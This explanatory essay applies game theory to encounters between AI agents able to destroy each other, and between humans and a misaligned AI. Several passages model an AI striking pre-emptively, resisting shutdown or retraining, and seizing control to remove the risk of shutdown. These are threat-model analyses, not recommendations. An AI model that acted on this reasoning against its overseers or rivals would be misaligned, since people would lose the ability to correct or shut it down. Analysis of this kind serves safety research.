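# Cooperation and defection between AI agents that can destroy each other and meet only once

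## What is the situation, and what must one know to analyse it?

Two agents meet once. Each can destroy or disable the other, and each makes a single choice to strike or hold back. Strategists took up this problem in the 1950s with the United States and the Soviet Union in mind. Schelling analysed it in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and reprinted the paper in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since asked whether two advanced AI systems, each with its own goals, would attack each other or leave each other alone. The analysis uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

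### The encounter

Agent A knows that agent B exists and has weapons that could destroy A. B knows the same about A. A strike is any attempt to destroy or disable the other agent, including by corrupting its software or seizing the data centres it runs on. Restraint means not striking. The agents exchange no messages beforehand, and each chooses without seeing the other's choice.

No court or police force can enforce a promise between the agents or punish an attack. *Mutual Fear and Conflict* (Baliga, 2023), a set of lecture slides on the economics of war, cites Thomas Hobbes, who described people in the same condition and concluded that distrust alone made striking first the most reasonable way to be safe.

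The single choice is an idealisation, since real agents could usually wait, threaten, or launch a partial attack. It is useful because a successful strike ends the relationship, and a destroyed agent cannot punish anyone later.

### The terms

A *payoff* is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome, counting everything the agent cares about. An agent that would rather live in peace than win a war gives peace the higher number. A *best reply* is the choice with the highest payoff against a particular choice by the other side. If oncoming drivers keep left, for example, the best reply is to keep left. A *dominant choice* has a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the other side does. If a shop earns more by cutting its prices whether or not the shop across the road does the same, cutting prices is its dominant choice.

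In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player gains by changing only its own choice. Two drivers are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right, so a game can have more than one equilibrium. A fact is *common knowledge* if each player knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Two people gain common knowledge of a fact if they watch each other hear it announced, but not if each reads it in a separate private letter.

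A *one-shot game* is played only once, as when a tourist haggles with a street seller in a town he will never visit again. In *repeated play*, as between a shopkeeper and a regular customer, a party who cheats today loses trade next week. Much everyday honesty depends on the prospect of losing future dealings, which A and B don't face because they meet only once.

A *first strike* lands before the other side has attacked. A *second strike* is the retaliation of an agent that has absorbed a first strike, as when a submarine fires after the enemy has wrecked the missiles on land. How dangerous a meeting is depends heavily on the probability, written *s* from here on, that a strike which lands first leaves the victim unable to reply. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a short formula for the nuclear case. Suppose that an attacker wins a prize V with probability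 s, suffers damage D with probability 1 − s, and pays a fixed cost I either way, while waiting is worth zero. Attack then pays once

V > (I + (1 − s)D) / s.

With D at 100 and I at zero, the prize must exceed about 11 if s is 0.9, 100 if s is 0.5, and 900 if s is 0.1. An enemy that will almost certainly hit back therefore deters an attack unless the prize is very large.

### The prisoner's dilemma

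The most famous one-shot game is named after a story about two prisoners. Schelling (1980) tells it in a footnote to the later edition of his book. The police question the prisoners separately. Each may confess to a moderate crime they committed together or accuse his partner of a serious one. An accuser goes free unless his partner accuses him too, and anyone accused gets a heavy sentence.

The table below shows the game with strikes in place of accusations. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's. The numbers only rank each agent's outcomes, from 3 for the best to 0 for the worst.

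| | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A strikes** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by striking and 2 by holding back. If B strikes, A gets 1 by striking and 0 by holding back. Striking is better for A in both cases, so it is A's dominant choice, and because the table is symmetric it is B's as well. Both therefore strike and get 1, although each would have got 2 if both had held back. Game theorists call restraint in such a game "cooperating" and striking "defecting". Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, since either player could gain by abandoning mutual cooperation and striking. *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on how people picture the game, notes the oddity that two less wise players would both have done better.

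Talking beforehand would not get the agents to cooperate. A promise not to attack doesn't change the payoffs, so each agent would still gain by breaking it. They would need a binding agreement, and nobody is there to enforce one.

The argument depends on the 3 in the table, which assumes that an unanswered strike beats peace. An agent that values peace above even a successful attack is playing a stag hunt, in which restraint is the best reply to restraint. Baliga finds both games in Hobbes. On the standard reading, greed in a world without government produces the prisoner's dilemma. But Hobbes also held that it is rational to seek peace when there is hope of it and to turn to war only when there is none, which makes peace the best reply to peace.

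### What each agent knows of the other

A player in the prisoner's dilemma needs to know only its own payoffs. Striking is better whatever the other player does, so the other's aims and reasoning don't matter. When neither choice is dominant, an agent has to judge what its rival is likely to do, and four levels of awareness are then worth distinguishing.

The most basic thing an agent can know is that the other exists. If only one agent knows this, it can prepare an ambush, and the other has no decision to make. In a speculative 2025 essay on wars between AI systems, the pseudonymous A. Nobody thinks that when two systems are about equally able, whichever detects the other first has an overwhelming advantage.

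An agent may also know which weapons the other has and whether enough of the other would survive a strike to retaliate. It can use this knowledge to estimate s. For example, a state that has counted its enemy's missile silos but cannot find its submarines has only part of this knowledge.

To know how the other agent reasons, one must know what it wants and how it chooses based on that. One can infer little of this from its weapons, because leaders with the same missiles may choose differently. In one version of Baliga's model, each of two countries knows how much it would lose by acting aggressively, but knows only the probabilities of what its rival would lose. Leaders who would lose very little attack whatever they expect, leaders who would lose a great deal never attack, and those in between attack only if they think they are likely enough to be attacked.

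The highest level is common knowledge of all this, and Schelling uses a story to show why the lower levels may not be enough. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. Yet the burglar "may think I want to shoot, and shoot first". Worse, he may think that the householder thinks that *he* wants to shoot. Each man could correctly believe that the other would rather not shoot and still fire, because he doubts that the other believes the same about him.

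Schelling tried to put this regress into a formula. Let P₁ be the probability that the other man really wants to attack, P₂ the probability that he thinks I really want to, P₃ the probability that he thinks I think he does, and so on. The overall chance that he attacks would then be

1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…

If every term is 5 per cent, three layers of suspicion give a 14 per cent chance of attack and ten layers give 40. Schelling rejected the formula because he thought nothing generated the series; each probability was a separate guess, and a player could add only as many as he had time or stamina for. He started again by assuming that both players know the basic likelihood of attack on each side, and that these likelihoods are "known to be known". This is close to common knowledge, which is a strong assumption for two strangers who meet on a staircase.

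### What may set AI agents apart

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) points out that the players in a game can be persons, firms, countries or AI agents, and that the theorems of game theory still hold when machines play. But AI agents could differ from other players in what they can know and do. The most important differences here are copies, readable code, speed and backups, all of which are assumptions about future agents.

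The two agents may be copies of each other, since anyone who holds a program can duplicate it. In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger include "brothers" with the same source code among the rivals that a new AI might face. An agent that knows it is facing its own copy has unusually good grounds for predicting the other's choice. Rivals from different developers would lack those grounds, and even copies become less alike once they have had different experiences.

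The assumption of readable code is that an agent can inspect or simulate its rival's program before choosing. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) limits the claim to "certain cases", and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) extends the theory to agents that see each other only in part. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that an agent could show a fake program. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) raises the possibility that, where the assumption holds, it might cut short the regress that troubled Schelling.

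What an agent learns from a rival's code can also soon go out of date, because the rival may change how it reasons. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that an AI agent's preferences might change during a game, and *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda, lists self-modification among the features of machine intelligence that may alter how agents deal with one another.

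The fast-action assumption is that an attack could be over before anyone can respond. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says that handing decisions to AI agents could in some circumstances increase the speed and scale of conflict. A. Nobody goes much further and imagines a rival being eliminated within seconds of the decision to attack. That may be conceivable for software on a network, but it is harder to believe for copies on disconnected machines, which someone or something has to reach physically. An automated defender might also respond quickly.

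Backups, by contrast, should lower s, because they make it difficult for a strike to destroy a rival for good. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, expected advanced systems to copy the part of themselves that encodes their goals and lock the copies in safe places. A stored copy may survive a strike, but it cannot retaliate without a computer, power, weapons and someone to switch it on. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* instead assumes that whoever wins the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broadly human abilities, dominates the loser so completely that no credible second strike remains. Nobody has settled which view is nearer the truth, and much of the later argument depends on it.

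### How the question reached AI

In the same 2007 talk, Omohundro, who then ran a company working on self-improving software, argued that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself and to acquire resources. Two such machines would have something to fight over. He called the balance between offence and defence a question "only beginning to be understood". He proposed one defence, "energy encryption", in which a weak system scrambles its stores of energy so that only it can unscramble them, and destroys the key if a stronger system takes it over. The stronger system would then gain no usable energy, so it does better to trade. This deters an attacker that wants the energy, but not one that strikes out of fear and only wants its rival gone.

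Omohundro (2009) proposed "Mutually Assured Distraction" in *Creating a Cooperative Future*. Each side makes itself so complicated that its competitors waste resources trying to model it, and this waste gives all sides a reason to prefer peaceful coexistence.

Turchin and Denkenberger considered how two rival AIs could come to exist at the same time. They estimate that if a thousand teams succeeded at random moments within one year, the first AI would precede the second by about eight hours, though they add that most actual teams work on narrower systems. They then take what should be the easiest case, in which both AIs mean well by humanity. If their goals were identical, one could switch itself off, and if their goals were compatible, the two could merge. But either might suspect the other of lying about its goals, and if they cannot prove their willingness to cooperate, both will arm.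 The result would be a cold war that Turchin and Denkenberger call "semi-stable", because fear of mutual destruction sustains it while near misses and each side's hope of final victory undermine it. The AIs' difficulty lies at the third level of awareness, since both are benevolent but neither can be sure that the other is.

More recent writers disagree about which game the parties are playing. *The Polarity Problem* treats the matter as a race between an attacker and a defender, decided by how long the attack and the defence each take to develop and how far the defender lags behind. The writer A. Nobody calls a pre-emptive strike the most rational strategy, arguing that a single AI bent on destroying its rivals would force all the others to attack first. That does not follow without numbers, because a small chance of meeting such an agent justifies a strike only if the expected loss from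 waiting is greater than the expected loss from starting a needless war. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes an encounter between human authorities and an AGI as an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, with one equilibrium in which both sides attack and another in which neither does.

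## Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

The situation is a prisoner's dilemma only if a first strike is likely enough to succeed. When most first strikes would fail, an agent does best to hold back no matter what its rival does. In a wide range between these cases, each agent does best to strike if the other strikes and hold back if the other holds back. The boundaries depend on what the agents stand to gain and lose, so it helps to work through a model with specific numbers.

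### An illustrative model

Suppose peace is worth 10 to each agent and destruction is worth 0. Destroying the rival adds 2, because the survivor can use the rival's resources. Striking subtracts 1 from the striker's payoff whether or not the strike works. A strike that lands first succeeds with probability s. If it fails, the victim retaliates, destroys the striker and keeps its 10. If both agents strike, each is equally likely to land first. Nobody has measured these quantities, and the numbers serve only to make the reasoning exact.

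Each payoff is now an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If both agents hold back, each gets 10.

- *A strikes and B holds back.* With probability s the strike succeeds, and A has 10 + 2 − 1 = 11. Otherwise B's retaliation destroys A, which has also paid for its strike, so A has −1. The average is 11s − (1 − s), or 12s − 1.
- *A holds back and B strikes.* A keeps its 10 if B's strike fails and has nothing if it succeeds. The average is 10(1 − s).
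- *Both strike.* Half the time A lands first and gets 12s − 1, as above. Half the time B lands first, and A gets 10(1 − s) less the 1 it spent on its own strike. The average of these is s + 4.

If B holds back, A does better to hold back too when 10 > 12s − 1, which means s is below 11/12, or about 0.917. If B strikes, A does better to hold back when 10(1 − s) > s + 4, which means s is below 6/11, or about 0.545. These two thresholds separate three kinds of encounter.

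| First-strike success (s) | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to a strike | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.545 | Restraint | Restraint | Restraint is dominant |
| 0.545 to 0.917 | Restraint | Strike | Stag hunt |
| Above 0.917 | Strike | Strike | Prisoner's dilemma |

Mutual attack is never worth more than 5, so both agents prefer peace to war at every value of s.

At s = 0.2, four out of five first strikes fail:

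| s = 0.2 | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 8, 1.4 |
| **A strikes** | 1.4, 8 | 4.2, 4.2 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back too and 1.4 by attacking. If B attacks, A gets 8 by holding back and 4.2 by attacking. A therefore does not need to trust B in order to hold back. It would do so even if it were certain that B was about to attack, because its own strike would probably fail and provoke the retaliation that destroys it.

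At s = 0.8 the encounter is a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, while either can catch a rabbit alone.

| s = 0.8 | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 2, 8.6 |
| **A strikes** | 8.6, 2 | 4.8, 4.8 |

There are now two equilibria in which each agent makes a definite choice. Either both hold back and get 10 each, or both strike and get 4.8 each. Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both, but A should hold back only if it is confident enough that B will too. One way to judge how confident A needs to be is to suppose it has no idea what B will do and gives even odds to each move. The move with the higher average payoff at those odds is called *risk-dominant*. At s = 0.8, restraint averages 6 and striking averages 6.7, so striking is risk-dominant. Restraint is risk-dominant when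 s is below 17/23, or about 0.739.

The same comparison works for any level of suspicion. Within the stag hunt, A does better to hold back as long as it thinks the probability that B will strike is below

(11 − 12s) / (5 − s).

A can tolerate an 86 per cent chance of attack at s = 0.6, 60 per cent at 0.7, 33 per cent at 0.8, and about 5 per cent at 0.9. Two agents at s = 0.9 are still in a stag hunt and both prefer peace, but either will attack if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above that 5 per cent, and each agent's suspicion can increase the other's.

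At s = 0.95 the game has become a prisoner's dilemma:

| s = 0.95 | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0.5, 10.4 |
| **A strikes** | 10.4, 0.5 | 4.95, 4.95 |

An agent that strikes when the other does not gets only 0.4 more than it would under peace. But striking is now the better choice whatever the other agent does, so both strike, and each ends up with about half of what it would have had under peace.

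### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

The best-known argument that advanced AI leads to a prisoner's dilemma concerns humans and an AI rather than two AIs, but the game has the same form. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers a misaligned AI, one with goals that humans do not want it to have. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. Humans attack by shutting the AI down or retraining it, and the AI attacks by any means that would stop humans from pursuing their goals. Both have reason to make the attack total, because a rival that survives may recover and retaliate.

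Salib and Goldstein value peace at 3,000 for each side. An unanswered attack gives the attacker 5,000 and the victim nothing, and mutual attack gives each side 1,000. They say only the order of the numbers matters, and they derive it from four assumptions: the winner gains the resources the loser would have used, attacks destroy some of what exists, offence has the advantage, so attacking is better than having to defend, and mutual attack destroys more than a one-sided attack.

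The assumption about offence is not enough to make the game a prisoner's dilemma. It explains why an agent that expects an attack should attack too, but this is also true in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, an unanswered attack must also be better for the attacker than peace, as it is in the first section's table, by 5,000 to 3,000. Salib and Goldstein restrict their argument to AIs of moderate power, which could not be sure of defeating humanity. The gain from winning must therefore be large enough to outweigh a real risk of losing.

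The prize is two-thirds of the value of peace in their table, but only a fifth in the illustrative model. If destroying the rival added 6.7 in the model instead of 2, to match the table's proportion, the prisoner's dilemma would begin at s = 0.66. The stag hunt would shrink to the range between 0.45 and 0.66, and restraint would be dominant below 0.45. A larger prize therefore makes the prisoner's dilemma more likely, but a rival that can usually retaliate still deters attack.

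Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that one could model the encounter as a stag hunt or as chicken. They choose the prisoner's dilemma because it applies widely and is the hardest of these games to escape, so a remedy would have to be unusually strong. These are good reasons to design remedies for the prisoner's dilemma, but they are not evidence that two agents would be in one.

### The case for a stag hunt

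*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, separates the decision to build weapons from the decision to use them. Suppose that building nuclear weapons lowers a state's payoff by 1, and that a state with them can take 2 from a rival without them. A state that builds alone gains 1 and its rival loses 2. If both build, neither can take anything and each loses 1. Each state does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither built.

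Once both sides have the weapons, the decision to use them is a different game. The essay assumes that neither side can strike without suffering retaliation, but that a first strike would weaken the retaliation. Mutual restraint is worth 0 to each side, attacking a restrained rival −2, mutual attack −4, and holding back while the rival attacks −5. This is a stag hunt in which restraint is fairly safe. With these numbers, a state should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to attack, which corresponds to s of about 0.68 in the illustrative model.

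A footnote to the essay adds that if retaliation were perfectly secure, restraint would be better whatever the rival did. The essay sets this case aside because real retaliatory forces are never perfectly secure. In the illustrative model, however, restraint stays dominant even without perfect security, until more than half of first strikes succeed.

The difference comes from assuming that the target of a failed strike keeps its full 10, which favours restraint. An agent that loses nothing from a failed attack has little reason to strike first. If a failed strike left its target with only 4, restraint would stop being dominant at s = 0.375 instead of 0.545, while the prisoner's dilemma would still begin at 0.917. How much security is enough therefore depends on how much harm a failed attack does. A failed attempt to corrupt an agent's software might do little harm, but an attack that wrecks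 half its data centres and still leaves it able to retaliate would do a great deal.

### What happens if an agent waits?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a gloomier conclusion by comparing a nuclear first strike with the deployment of AGI. For the nuclear case, it uses the first-strike formula from the previous section. With a prize of 2, damage of 10 and a cost of 1, attacking is better than peace when s is above 11/12. The illustrative model becomes a prisoner's dilemma at the same threshold, because the formula makes the same comparison between striking and peace. If retaliation does more damage, the prize has to be larger to make an attack worthwhile.

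The AGI half concerns two developers, either of which may deploy first. Let π be the probability that the deployed system is safe. The leader then wins a prize V, and the follower gets nothing if the winner takes all. If the system is unsafe, both suffer ruin D. The leader also pays a cost I, so the payoffs are

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected ruin is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares them. Leading is better than following whenever V is more than I/π, however large D is. If π is 0.5 and I is 1, a developer would rather lead for any prize above 2. But deployment is worth more than zero only if the prize exceeds 12 when D is 10, or 102 when D is 100. The paper calls the range between 2 and this higher threshold the "suicide region". A developer in this region deploys even though it expects a loss, and the region widens as the possible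 catastrophe gets worse.

With a prize of 6 and a loss of 10 from ruin, leading is worth −3 and following −5, so a developer that expects its rival to deploy should try to deploy first. But if neither deploys, both get 0, which is better than −3. Each should therefore wait if the other will wait and race if the other will race. If joint waiting is worth zero, this holds throughout the suicide region, so the race there is a stag hunt. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only above the upper threshold, where deploying is better than waiting even against a rival that would have waited.

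The paper deliberately leaves joint waiting out of its comparison. It assumes that a race is already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as the default. It contrasts this with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint is stable if an accident would be severe enough. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* has a similar result. If catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10 per cent.

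The comparison therefore treats waiting differently in its two halves, since a state that waits in the nuclear half survives, while a developer that waits in the AGI half lets its rival deploy. Waiting would not protect a state that was certain of an incoming nuclear attack either, and the illustrative model has a separate boundary, at 0.545, for an agent in that position. Because D cancels, fear of a shared catastrophe will not restrain a developer that is sure its rival will go ahead, but this does not show that two developers would race if each could be confident that the other would wait.

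The two dangers still differ. An attacker can hope to prevent nuclear retaliation by destroying the victim's weapons in the first strike, but a catastrophe caused by an unsafe AI would hit the developer that deployed it regardless of what the rival had left.

### When chicken fits instead

In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. Each wants to keep going if the other will swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. For the agents to be playing Chicken, each would have to do best by striking if the other shows restraint, but by showing restraint if the other strikes. The illustrative model can never meet both conditions, because s would have to be both above 0.917 and below 0.545.

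The game can be chicken if striking back is worse than holding back against a rival that strikes. Suppose that when both agents strike, both are destroyed, perhaps because each weapon is already on its way when the other lands. Mutual attack is then worth −1 to each agent instead of s + 4. At s = 0.95, an agent facing a strike gets 0.5 by holding back and −1 by striking. It still gets more from striking a rival that holds back than from peace, so the game is chicken. When s is below 0.917, restraint is dominant. No value of s produces a stag hunt.

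In two of the three equilibria, one agent strikes and the other holds back, but two identical agents that cannot communicate have no way to settle which one strikes. In the third, each strikes at random with a probability of about 21 per cent, so the chance that at least one strikes is about 38 per cent. This is much safer than the prisoner's dilemma at the same value of s, where both are certain to strike.

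An agent can also do better by giving in if the winner leaves the loser something. Salib and Goldstein consider a law under which humans may not delete or reprogram an AI but may make it work for human ends. If humans exploit the AI in this way, it gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by fighting back. If they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. The AI therefore has the payoffs of a player in chicken, who does best by yielding to an aggressive opponent and attacking a peaceful one. Humans do better by exploiting the AI whatever it does, so the only equilibrium is for humans to exploit and the AI to obey. Salib and Goldstein point out that humans who left the AI alone out of kindness would make themselves less safe.

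This peace is fragile. The AI will obey only if it gets more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans will exploit it rather than leave it alone only if they keep more than 3,000. Together they need more than 4,000, so an unanswered attack worth 5,000 leaves enough for both, but one worth 3,999 would not. Chicken therefore describes a struggle to subdue a rival better than a struggle to destroy it, since an agent that expects to be destroyed gains little by giving in.

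### Why repetition may not help

The usual remedy for a prisoner's dilemma is to play it many times. If the ranks in the first section's table, from 3 down to 0, are points scored in each round, an agent that betrays a cooperative partner gets 3 instead of 2. If the partner betrays it in return in every later round, the agent gets 1 a round instead of 2. The agent thus gains 1 point once and loses 1 in every later round, so betrayal leaves it no better off if it can expect at least one more round.

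This calculation assumes that the victim survives to the next round. At s = 0.95, a first strike removes the victim 19 times in 20, and the payoffs already include retaliation in the remaining case, so promising further punishment adds nothing. Salib and Goldstein make the same point about a contract in which humans and an AI agree not to destroy each other. If the AI broke the contract and won, no working court would remain to hear the case, and there might be no humans left to sue.

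A shared future can still make peace more valuable, because a destroyed rival cannot trade. Suppose continued dealings between the agents add some amount to the 10 that each gets from peace. At s = 0.95, any addition above 0.4 makes restraint the best reply to restraint and turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But the addition must exceed 4.85 before restraint is also the better choice for an agent that thinks its rival is equally likely to attack or show restraint.

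Salib and Goldstein base their proposal on this effect. They would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue, so that humans and AIs could trade goods and services in small transactions that a court can enforce. In their example, each exchange is worth 3 to each side and an unanswered attack is worth 5,000, so only the prospect of at least 1,667 exchanges could deter an attack. They recognise that the result is a stag hunt, in which mutual attack remains an equilibrium, but they argue that trade is risk-dominant because its long-run gains are so large. If the other side is equally likely to attack or trade, attacking yields an average of 3,000 in their game, so trade is risk-dominant only if it is worth more than 6,000 in total, which requires more than 2,000 exchanges.

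Salib and Goldstein's appendix includes a smaller version of the game that lasts three rounds. Cooperation brings each side 4 a round, an unanswered attack brings the attacker 10, and mutual attack brings each side 2. Three rounds of cooperation therefore bring 12, more than an unanswered attack. Salib and Goldstein conclude that cooperation is the only risk-dominant equilibrium, but if the other side is equally likely to attack or cooperate, attacking and cooperating in the first round both average 6. With a fourth round, cooperating would average more.

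The example also depends on a rule that an attacker ends with a total of 10, whatever it had earned before. If it kept the 8 it had gained from two rounds of trade, attacking in the last round would bring its total to 18, compared with 12 from trading again. Each side would foresee this and attack a round earlier, and the same reasoning would repeat until both attacked in the first round. The rule makes sense if the 10 stands for everything a victor could own. Otherwise, peace requires that there be no known last round and that future trade always be worth more than an attack. Each side must also continue to have something the other wants. Salib and Goldstein accept that their remedy would do little good once humans had nothing left to sell.

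A long future can encourage an attack, as in the model in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. An AI earns a fixed reward each period and faces some probability that humans will shut it down. It can permanently remove this risk by seizing control, but must give up some reward once to do so. If it values each period's reward at 99 per cent of the one before and the risk of shutdown is 1 per cent a period, it will attack unless that means giving up more than about 49 periods' reward. If it values each period's reward at only 90 per cent of the one before and the risk is 10 per cent, it will give up no more than 3.7 periods' reward. Patience sustains cooperation in an ordinary repeated game, but here it favours attack because a patient agent has more to lose from a recurring risk of shutdown.

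The peaceful equilibrium, one of two in this model, exists only if the AI would be worse off if it attacked humans who trust it. The model assumes that the AI's attack always succeeds, so retaliation cannot deter it, and the losses from attacking have to do so instead. In the illustrative model with s = 1, those losses would have to rise from 1 to more than 2 to deter the AI.

But the paper keeps the risk of shutdown fixed even when humans choose to trust the AI. In this model, the AI gains only safety from shutdown by winning, so if trust meant that humans would never shut it down, it would earn the same reward in each later period whether it attacked or not. Attacking would reduce its payoff, and it would also lose the reward for the period it spent fighting. Peace would then be an equilibrium even for an AI that cared nothing about humans.

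## Why might agents that both prefer peace still attack?

At s = 0.8, the illustrative model is a stag hunt. Both agents prefer peace, but either will attack if it is afraid enough of being attacked. Political scientists call it a *Hobbesian trap* when two sides attack each other out of fear although neither wanted a fight.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis observed that even states satisfied with the way things are find it hard to reach goals they share. He partly blamed leaders' failure to understand the spiral of mutual fear they were in. Later models show that agents who understand this spiral perfectly can still fall into it.

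### How fear feeds on itself

Schelling's argument begins with a small chance that B will attack for reasons other than fear. B might be one of the few agents that want a fight, or it might mistake a fault in its warning system for an attack. This possibility makes A slightly more willing to strike first. B can work this out, so it has to worry about A's nervousness as well as A's aims, and it becomes more willing to strike too. A can work that out in turn, and the danger grows with each step even though neither agent's aims have changed.

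A small risk of accidental attack may not lead either agent to attack deliberately. Suppose A and B are exactly alike, and each has a 5 per cent chance of striking by mistake. At s = 0.8, an agent holds back unless it thinks its rival is more than 33 per cent likely to strike, so neither changes its plans. Fear spreads only if the 5 per cent risk leads some agents to strike, the added risk from those agents leads others to strike, and so on.

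*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) finds Schelling's reasoning in Thucydides' history of the war between Athens and Sparta. Diplomats from Corcyra told the Athenians that Sparta feared them and was already preparing for war, so Athens should act first. Diplomats from Corinth gave the Spartans the same warning about Athens. Both sides came to expect a war, and war followed. Such cases illustrate the trap but can't establish how common it is, because historians disagree about motives. The First World War is the usual modern example, yet *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) notes that the historian Fischer blamed it on German plans for expansion.

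### How a few aggressors can make everyone strike

Hobbes thought that even if "the wicked were fewer than the righteous", people who could not tell them apart would have to suspect everyone. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, proved a formal version of this. In their model, the players are two governments deciding whether to buy new weapons. Baliga and Sjöström say the model can also describe a decision to attack, as long as the advantage of striking first is not so large that the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

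The theorem is easiest to follow in the illustrative model at s = 0.8. Each agent has a private taste for striking, x, which adds to its payoff whenever it strikes. A negative x might represent moral reluctance, and a positive x an unusually strong desire for the rival's resources. Any value between −2.7 and 1.5 is equally likely, so the average agent is somewhat reluctant. Each agent knows this range and its own x, but not the other's x.

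An agent that is sure its rival will hold back strikes only if 8.6 + x is more than the 10 it gets from peace, which means x is above 1.4. Only 1 agent in 42 is this aggressive. An agent that is sure its rival will strike compares 4.8 + x with the 2 it would get by holding back, and every agent in the range then prefers to strike. In between, if p is the probability that the rival strikes, an agent strikes when

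x > 1.4 − 4.2p.

Now start from the assumption that nobody will strike, and see how far the agents' reasoning takes them.

| Round of reasoning | Chance of a strike so far | Agents that now strike | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | x above 1.4 | 1/42 |
| 2 | 1/42 | x above 1.3 | 2/42 |
| 3 | 2/42 | x above 1.2 | 3/42 |
| 15 | 14/42 | x above 0 | 15/42 |
| 29 | 28/42 | x above −1.4 | 29/42 |
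| 42 | 41/42 | x above −2.7 | all |

The aggressive agents attack no matter what they expect their rival to do. The risk of meeting one is enough to make agents with x between 1.3 and 1.4 attack too, though they would have held back against a rival they trusted. Those agents raise the chance of being attacked by another 1/42, which leads the next group to attack. The last to join are agents so peaceful that they would hold back unless they thought an attack about 98 per cent likely.

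One in 42 agents is aggressive, so in 95 per cent of encounters neither agent is. Both would prefer peace even to striking without retaliation, but they attack each other anyway. On average, each gets a payoff of 4.2 instead of the 10 it would get from peace.

Making aggressive agents rarer lengthens the reasoning but doesn't change its conclusion that every agent strikes. If x ranged only up to 1.41, 1 agent in 411 would be aggressive, and it would take 107 rounds of reasoning instead of 42 to reach that conclusion. Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium again only when no agents are aggressive.

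The rounds are steps in reasoning that happen before anyone acts. An agent that stopped after five rounds would estimate a 12 per cent chance of a strike and would usually hold back. Agents that think less deeply could therefore be more peaceful here, but they would be making a mistake if their rivals had followed the reasoning to the end.

### The proof and its conditions

The example has no other equilibrium. Suppose that agents with x above some value t strike and the rest hold back. The share that strikes is then (1.5 − t)/4.2. An agent with x equal to t must be indifferent between striking and holding back, so t must equal 1.4 − 4.2 × (1.5 − t)/4.2. The right side simplifies to t − 0.1, which cannot equal t, so no such t exists.

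The general proof has the same form. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each government has a private cost of arming, c. A government that arms against an unarmed rival gains μ, and one that stays unarmed against an armed rival loses d. F(c) is the probability that a government's cost is c or less. Their *multiplier condition* is that

F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible c.

In the example, c is 1.5 − x, μ is 0.1 and d is 4.3. Suppose that some governments stay unarmed in equilibrium. All governments face the same chance that the rival arms, so there must be a cutoff c* such that those with lower costs arm and those with higher costs do not. A government at the cutoff is indifferent, which means

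c* = (1 − F(c*)) × μ + F(c*) × d.

The left side is the government's cost of arming. The right side is its expected gain from arming: μ if the rival is unarmed, and the avoided loss d if the rival is armed. Since μ is positive, the right side is more than F(c*) × d, so c* is too, which contradicts the multiplier condition. If the two governments had different cutoffs, the same argument would apply to the lower one.

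The theorem requires three conditions besides the presence of a few aggressors. Every player must prefer to arm if it is certain that its rival will. The players' tastes must also be independent, so that A can't infer anything about B's taste from its own. Two copies of one program would violate this, since each could infer the other's taste from its own. Finally, the multiplier condition requires enough players at every level of reluctance for the fear to spread.

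Fear also does not spread if one side's taste is common knowledge. Suppose everyone knows that B has x = 0. Only the aggressive 1 in 42 agents are certain to attack B, and B can tolerate a 33 per cent chance of attack, so B can hold back. A can work this out, so it holds back too unless it is aggressive.

### Where the spread stops

Some agents may be so reluctant to strike that they would rather absorb an attack than return it. Suppose x instead ranges from −4.8 to 1.5, again with every value equally likely. Now 1 agent in 63 is aggressive, and almost a third would never strike. Each round of reasoning adds only two-thirds as many agents as the one before, so in total 1 agent in 21 strikes, namely those with x above 1.2. Baliga and Sjöström's later paper shows that this is the only equilibrium for uniform tastes of this kind. The chance that at least one agent in a pair strikes is about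 9 per cent.

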